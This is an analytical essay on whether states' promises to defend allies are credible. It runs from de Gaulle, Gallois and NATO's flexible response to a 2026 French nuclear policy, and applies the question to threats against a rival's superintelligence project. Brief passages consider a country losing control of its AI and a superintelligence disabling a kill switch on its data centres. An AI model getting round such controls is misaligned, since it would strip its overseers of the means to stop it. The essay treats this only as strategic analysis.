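French President Charles de Gaulle told President Kennedy in Paris in 1961 that he expected an American president to order a nuclear attack only if he felt that American territory was directly threatened, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961). De Gaulle said that the United States had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons when the Atlantic alliance began, but that each superpower could now destroy the other, so a president would find it extremely hard to order such an attack. He thought the same was true of the Soviet Union, and would be true of France once it had nuclear weapons.

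People often sum up his doubt by asking whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Those words do not appear in the published record of this talk, parts of which remain secret. The question of whether to risk New York or Chicago for Berlin or Paris dates to the 1950s, according to *The Primacy of Alliance* (Freedman, 2013).

Kennedy replied that the defence of Europe and the defence of the United States were "one and the same thing". He said the United States would face certain defeat if an enemy took over Europe's resources and manpower. De Gaulle answered politely that he believed the president, but asked whether anyone could be certain. De Gaulle was not sure that Moscow believed it, or even that the Americans did. He added that in Kennedy's place, he would not know when he would use the weapons either.

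Kennedy then asked how France would convince the Germans that it would use its bomb to defend them. De Gaulle said that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic, so France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defence than the United States felt to France's. His point about interests is fair, but it implies that a guarantee's credibility is a matter of degree, which also supports Kennedy's case.

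Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general who helped shape French nuclear strategy, developed the doubt into a theory. Gallois (1962), in *Conséquences stratégiques et politiques de l'existence d'armes de destruction massive*, argued that a state defending an ally in earlier wars might lose the troops it sent, a province, or its independence for a few years, but in a nuclear war it might lose everything. He thought a people might accept that risk to defend its own territory or sovereignty, but hardly to defend another nation, however friendly.

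Gallois found support in Washington from Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as secretary of state in 1959. Herter had told senators that he could not "conceive of any President involving us in all-out nuclear war" unless the country itself was in danger of devastation. Gallois concluded that alliances had become precarious, and that countries that wanted to be safe needed either their own weapons or a full political union with a single government deciding for all of them.

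Gallois admitted that the alliance had held in Europe because the United States treated Western Europe as vital and would run serious risks for it. He also praised Dulles for ignoring his allies' pleas for caution over Matsu, an island group near Quemoy that the Chinese Nationalists controlled. That example fits his theory badly because American survival did not depend on Matsu. His rule is therefore too strict, since states sometimes run nuclear risks for others and their enemies sometimes believe they will.

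Private doubts in Washington also did not settle whether the threat was credible. Freedman quotes President Nixon telling his advisers in 1969 that the "nuclear umbrella in NATO is a lot of crap", but Moscow did not know he had said it.

### How NATO tried to answer it

Kennedy first answered this question by pointing to the American army in Europe. He told de Gaulle that the troops were there so that an attack on the allies would be "physically and automatically an attack on the United States". The troops worked like the forfeits in Ellsberg's theory, because a president who did nothing after thousands of American soldiers had died would lose a great deal.

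NATO's second answer was flexible response, the strategy that replaced massive retaliation in the 1960s. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, described its origins in GBH's *Interview with Denis Healey* (1987). The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to defend Europe without nuclear weapons, while the Germans wanted to keep massive retaliation. Healey said his compromise was for NATO to fight with conventional weapons until the enemy was about to overrun it, then use nuclear weapons in stages, giving Moscow a chance to stop at each one.

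A threat to take a small first step is easier to believe than a threat of immediate general war, but the allies still had to agree to take that step. Healey and McNamara set up a planning group in which NATO's defence ministers would face the problem. Healey told GBH that the European members would not agree to any actual use of nuclear weapons, even nuclear landmines in remote Turkish mountain passes. He came to regard the strategy as fatally flawed.

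The third answer was consultation. Another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) shows that, at the end of the Paris talks, Kennedy promised to consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, unless an attack was so imminent that it threatened American survival. He also wanted the allies without nuclear weapons to have a voice in their own security. Consultation may reassure allies, but it can also make a threat less believable. Gallois thought that a coalition tends to adopt the views of its weakest member, or of the one with the least at stake.

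Healey thought a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed a 95% chance to feel reassured. This became known as Healey's theorem. The first figure fits the earlier inequality, since a 5% chance deters if the harm is more than twenty times the gain. But at 5%, an ally would still face a 95% chance of being abandoned. SWP (2025), a German research institute, adds that a nuclear promise must also be tolerable to the state that makes it. Because that state has to put its own homeland first, the institute calls the promise a commitment and not a guarantee.

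Santoro and Glosserman (2016), in *Healey is Wrong*, argued that the problem had reversed. America's allies in Asia trusted Washington to retaliate but feared that its rivals did not believe it would. A Japanese participant in one discussion said he was confident that the United States would answer a North Korean attack, but that he would be dead by then.

Both arguments make AI a harder case. Retaliation after a rival has built superintelligence would be as little use to an ally as it would be to that Japanese participant, so the ally needs a promise of action before that happens. Healey's 5% might not deter a builder that expected permanent supremacy, so a promise to stop it would have to be far more credible to the builder as well as to the ally.

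### The French offer of 2026

France now has to answer the question that Kennedy put to de Gaulle. In March 2025, President Emmanuel Macron opened what he called a "strategic debate" about protecting Europe with French nuclear weapons, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security*. European doubts about Washington grew later that year after the American National Security Strategy, which HCSS's *Shields and Spears* (2026) describes as turning towards homeland defence and the Western Hemisphere.

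A year later, Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence". France would build more warheads, expanding its arsenal for the first time since at least 1992, and could temporarily send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026) reported that he would not share the decision to use the weapons. He also would not give a "rigid" guarantee, according to a press article reproduced by the anti-nuclear campaign group ICAN France (2026).

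Ten countries had joined by the autumn, including Germany, Poland and Britain. Defence24's *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow* describes an October exercise in which British fighters protected French aircraft simulating a nuclear strike. *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that Sweden held an exercise with France in November, again without real nuclear weapons. The three Baltic states, the most exposed to Russia, do not take part.

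Macron justified the policy by asking whether the survival of France's closest partners could be in danger without affecting France's own vital interests, according to Hindustan Times' *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*. Kennedy made much the same argument, and de Gaulle doubted it. The argument is not entirely new in France, since Ifri (2026) finds the idea that events abroad can affect French vital interests in the 1972 defence White Paper.

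Experts cited by LB.ua's *WSJ* (2026) think it is still unclear whether Moscow would believe that Paris would risk a nuclear attack for its allies. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that France's policy can succeed only if NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continue. A joint French and German statement, quoted in AFP's *Europe reacts to Macron's atomic offer* (2026), likewise says European security still relies on American extended deterrence. France is also due to elect a new president in April 2027, who could drop the policy.

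A French nuclear guarantee can add to deterrence even if nobody fully trusts it. Britain used to argue that a second centre of decision would make Moscow more cautious, because the Soviets might guess right about Washington and wrong about London. If Moscow puts the chance of a nuclear response at 5% for each of two independent powers, the chance that at least one responds is nearly 10%. Freedman calls the British claim contrived, and thinks its real purpose was to show that a country could have its own bomb and still believe in the American promise. A second power makes it easier to reach the 5% credibility that Healey thought would deter the Russians, but the combined figure is still far below the 95% he thought was needed to reassure allies.

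### How much a protector would have to care

De Gaulle and Gallois doubted promises to defend others because they took self-defence so seriously. Their argument therefore suggests that a state's threat against an AI project is credible when the state is trying to save itself, but not when it is trying to save an ally. Kennedy replied that saving an ally and saving oneself can overlap. The survival test can show how much they must overlap for a promise to be credible.

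Suppose an ally faces a 90% danger from a rival's AI project. As in earlier examples, a strike by its protector has a 70% chance of ending the danger and a 40% chance of getting the protector destroyed. The strike cuts the ally's danger by 63 percentage points, from 90% to 27%. The last column of the table shows how much the protector must value the ally's survival, relative to its own, for the strike to be worthwhile.

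| Danger to the protector itself | Its chance of survival if it waits | Its chance of survival if it strikes | Value it must place on the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 10% | 90% | 58% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 55% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 51% | None |

These invented numbers make the promise look more credible than it is. They leave out any harm that retaliation does to the ally, and they include the ally's survival as a benefit even if the protector no longer exists.

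### When the danger is shared

If a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens both the protector and its ally, the protector has reason to carry out the threat to save itself, even if it doesn't care about the ally (last row of the table). The ally should believe the threat about as much as the rival does, and would have the same reason to believe it without a treaty.

The protector will act on its own estimate of the danger. The United States might expect its submarines to keep it safe and put its danger at 30%, while an ally with no nuclear weapons puts its own at 90%. The ally would then want a strike that its protector had good reason to postpone. The protector might also make a deal with the rival that kept both of them safe but left out the ally.

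A state could save itself by attacking and still bring ruin on its ally. De Gaulle warned Kennedy that a war with tactical nuclear weapons could devastate Western and Central Europe while the United States and Russia escaped. Similarly, China might answer an attack on its data centres by hitting American bases in Japan, so Japan's leaders could dread such an attack even if they were quite sure the United States would carry it out.

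### When a rival coerces only the ally

A rival might have AI good enough to shut down a small country's power grid and banks but not to disable American missiles. The rival could then demand territory or obedience from that country and leave the United States alone. Gallois called this kind of move the politics of the *fait accompli*. He foresaw that a bold nuclear power could take what it wanted from unprotected countries as long as it avoided the vital interests of other nuclear powers.

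Only the ally's independence is at stake here, so the first row of the table applies to the protector. Few governments value another country's survival 63% as much as their own, so the ally should not believe a promise to bomb the rival's data centres. The rival may also care more about the dispute than the protector does. Santoro and Glosserman quote a Chinese strategist who said that territory in East Asia was a vital interest for China, while America's main interest was the credibility of its promises.

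The ally can reasonably believe that the protector would carry out smaller measures. If a smaller measure cut the risk of the protector's destruction from 40% to 5%, with the same chance of success, the required value would fall from 63% to 8%. The protector could also lend its AI to defend the ally's networks, which would work by denial and carry little risk of war. Kaufmann gave much the same advice in 1954, when he argued that ordinary wars should be fought with conventional forces.

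Some allies could expect more protection because of what they make. Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines used to print them. A rival that gained control of either could turn a partial lead in AI into a decisive one. Kennedy's argument about Europe's resources would then apply to a few factories, though most allies have none like them. The protector would no longer be in the first row of the table. If its own danger rose to 30%, it would need to value the ally at only 24%.

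### When the protector is the builder

If the United States builds superintelligence, its allies may fear the United States, because their independence would be at stake and its own would not. Everyone, including Americans, would still be in danger if the United States lost control of the AI.

A United States that could shoot down enemy missiles could defend its allies at little risk to itself, so its promise to protect them from others would become easier to believe. Gallois's objection rested on that risk, most of which would be gone. But the United States would also need its allies less, and its promise to respect their independence would become harder to believe because, as in Fearon's commitment problem between enemies, nobody could hold it to that promise.

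Forethought, a research organisation studying the effects of advanced AI, suggests that allies could demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the data centres if the United States later cut off their access to its AI. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* presents this as a late-stage step, for when governments fully recognise what AI means for their power.

A superintelligence might find a way to disable the switch, and a thief or a hacker might use it. Washington would also have to give foreigners the power to destroy its most valuable asset. De Gaulle told Kennedy that nobody believed any country would put its atomic weapons in the hands of others, and he did not ask for American weapons. An ally should therefore believe a promise of restraint only if the means of enforcing it are in place before the project succeeds, and it has little reason to expect Washington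 to allow this.

### When the data centres stand on allied soil

Forethought also mentions putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. Data centres on allied territory would be similarly vulnerable, because the host could cut off their electricity. The host might also hope for protection, reasoning that a rival could not attack the site without attacking the United States.

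American troops in Germany are the nearest precedent, but a data centre is a weaker commitment. It has few staff, its owner can insure the building, and customers can move their work elsewhere, as many of Amazon's did after Iran's strikes in the Gulf.

If the site runs ordinary cloud services, neither country's survival is at stake. The host can expect help with air defence and perhaps a limited reprisal, but should not expect the protector to risk its own cities. If the site houses the protector's leading AI project during a close race, the protector may fear for its own survival and respond with much greater force. But it would be defending its computers rather than the host, so the host's protection might end when the next generation of computers is built elsewhere.

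Hosting data centres also creates a new danger for the host country. A rival that would never bomb a data centre in Virginia might think it could get away with bombing one owned by the same company in Norway or the Emirates. The host could become a target in an AI race even though it had no project of its own.

### A deterrent for the middle powers

Gallois advised countries that doubted their protectors to get weapons of their own. Some writers now give similar advice to middle powers, states with wealth or useful industries but no leading AI project. Forethought advises them to build factories, robots and chip plants that a superintelligence would need, and to keep a nuclear second-strike capability. Davidson suggests they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, though he admits this is far outside current politics.

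The chip threat needs no missiles, but it has its own credibility problem. A country that carried out the threat because it feared domination by one superpower would help another build the same technology. Washington might well conclude that the Netherlands or Japan would not follow through.

A nuclear threat to defend the country's own survival would pass Gallois's test, but most middle powers have no nuclear weapons. Britain has them, but it depends on American-made Trident missiles, which is a problem if the United States is the AI builder it fears. France is more independent, but even its deterrent might weaken. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The country leading in AI could then build the means to destroy a rival's nuclear forces faster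 than the rival could build protection. Fearon's list of hidden bombs and submarines in lakes suggests that a determined state could still find a way to maintain a deterrent, but few middle powers could afford many such measures.

The most ambitious idea is for middle powers to form their own version of MAIM and threaten to sabotage any superintelligence bid. Their survival would be at stake, so nobody should doubt their motive. The main objection is that they may lack the means. Few of them could reach a well-defended data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, and a superpower could punish them severely for trying. An attack with the same odds as the doubtful strike described earlier would make sense only if they put the danger above 92%.

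A coalition would have more hackers, spies and money than one government, but the effect on credibility depends on whether members can act alone. If five governments must all agree and each has an independent 80% chance of saying yes, the coalition acts only 33% of the time. If each can act alone and has an independent 20% chance of doing so, at least one acts 67% of the time. The second arrangement makes the threat much easier to believe, but it also lets one government's false alarm draw all five into a war.
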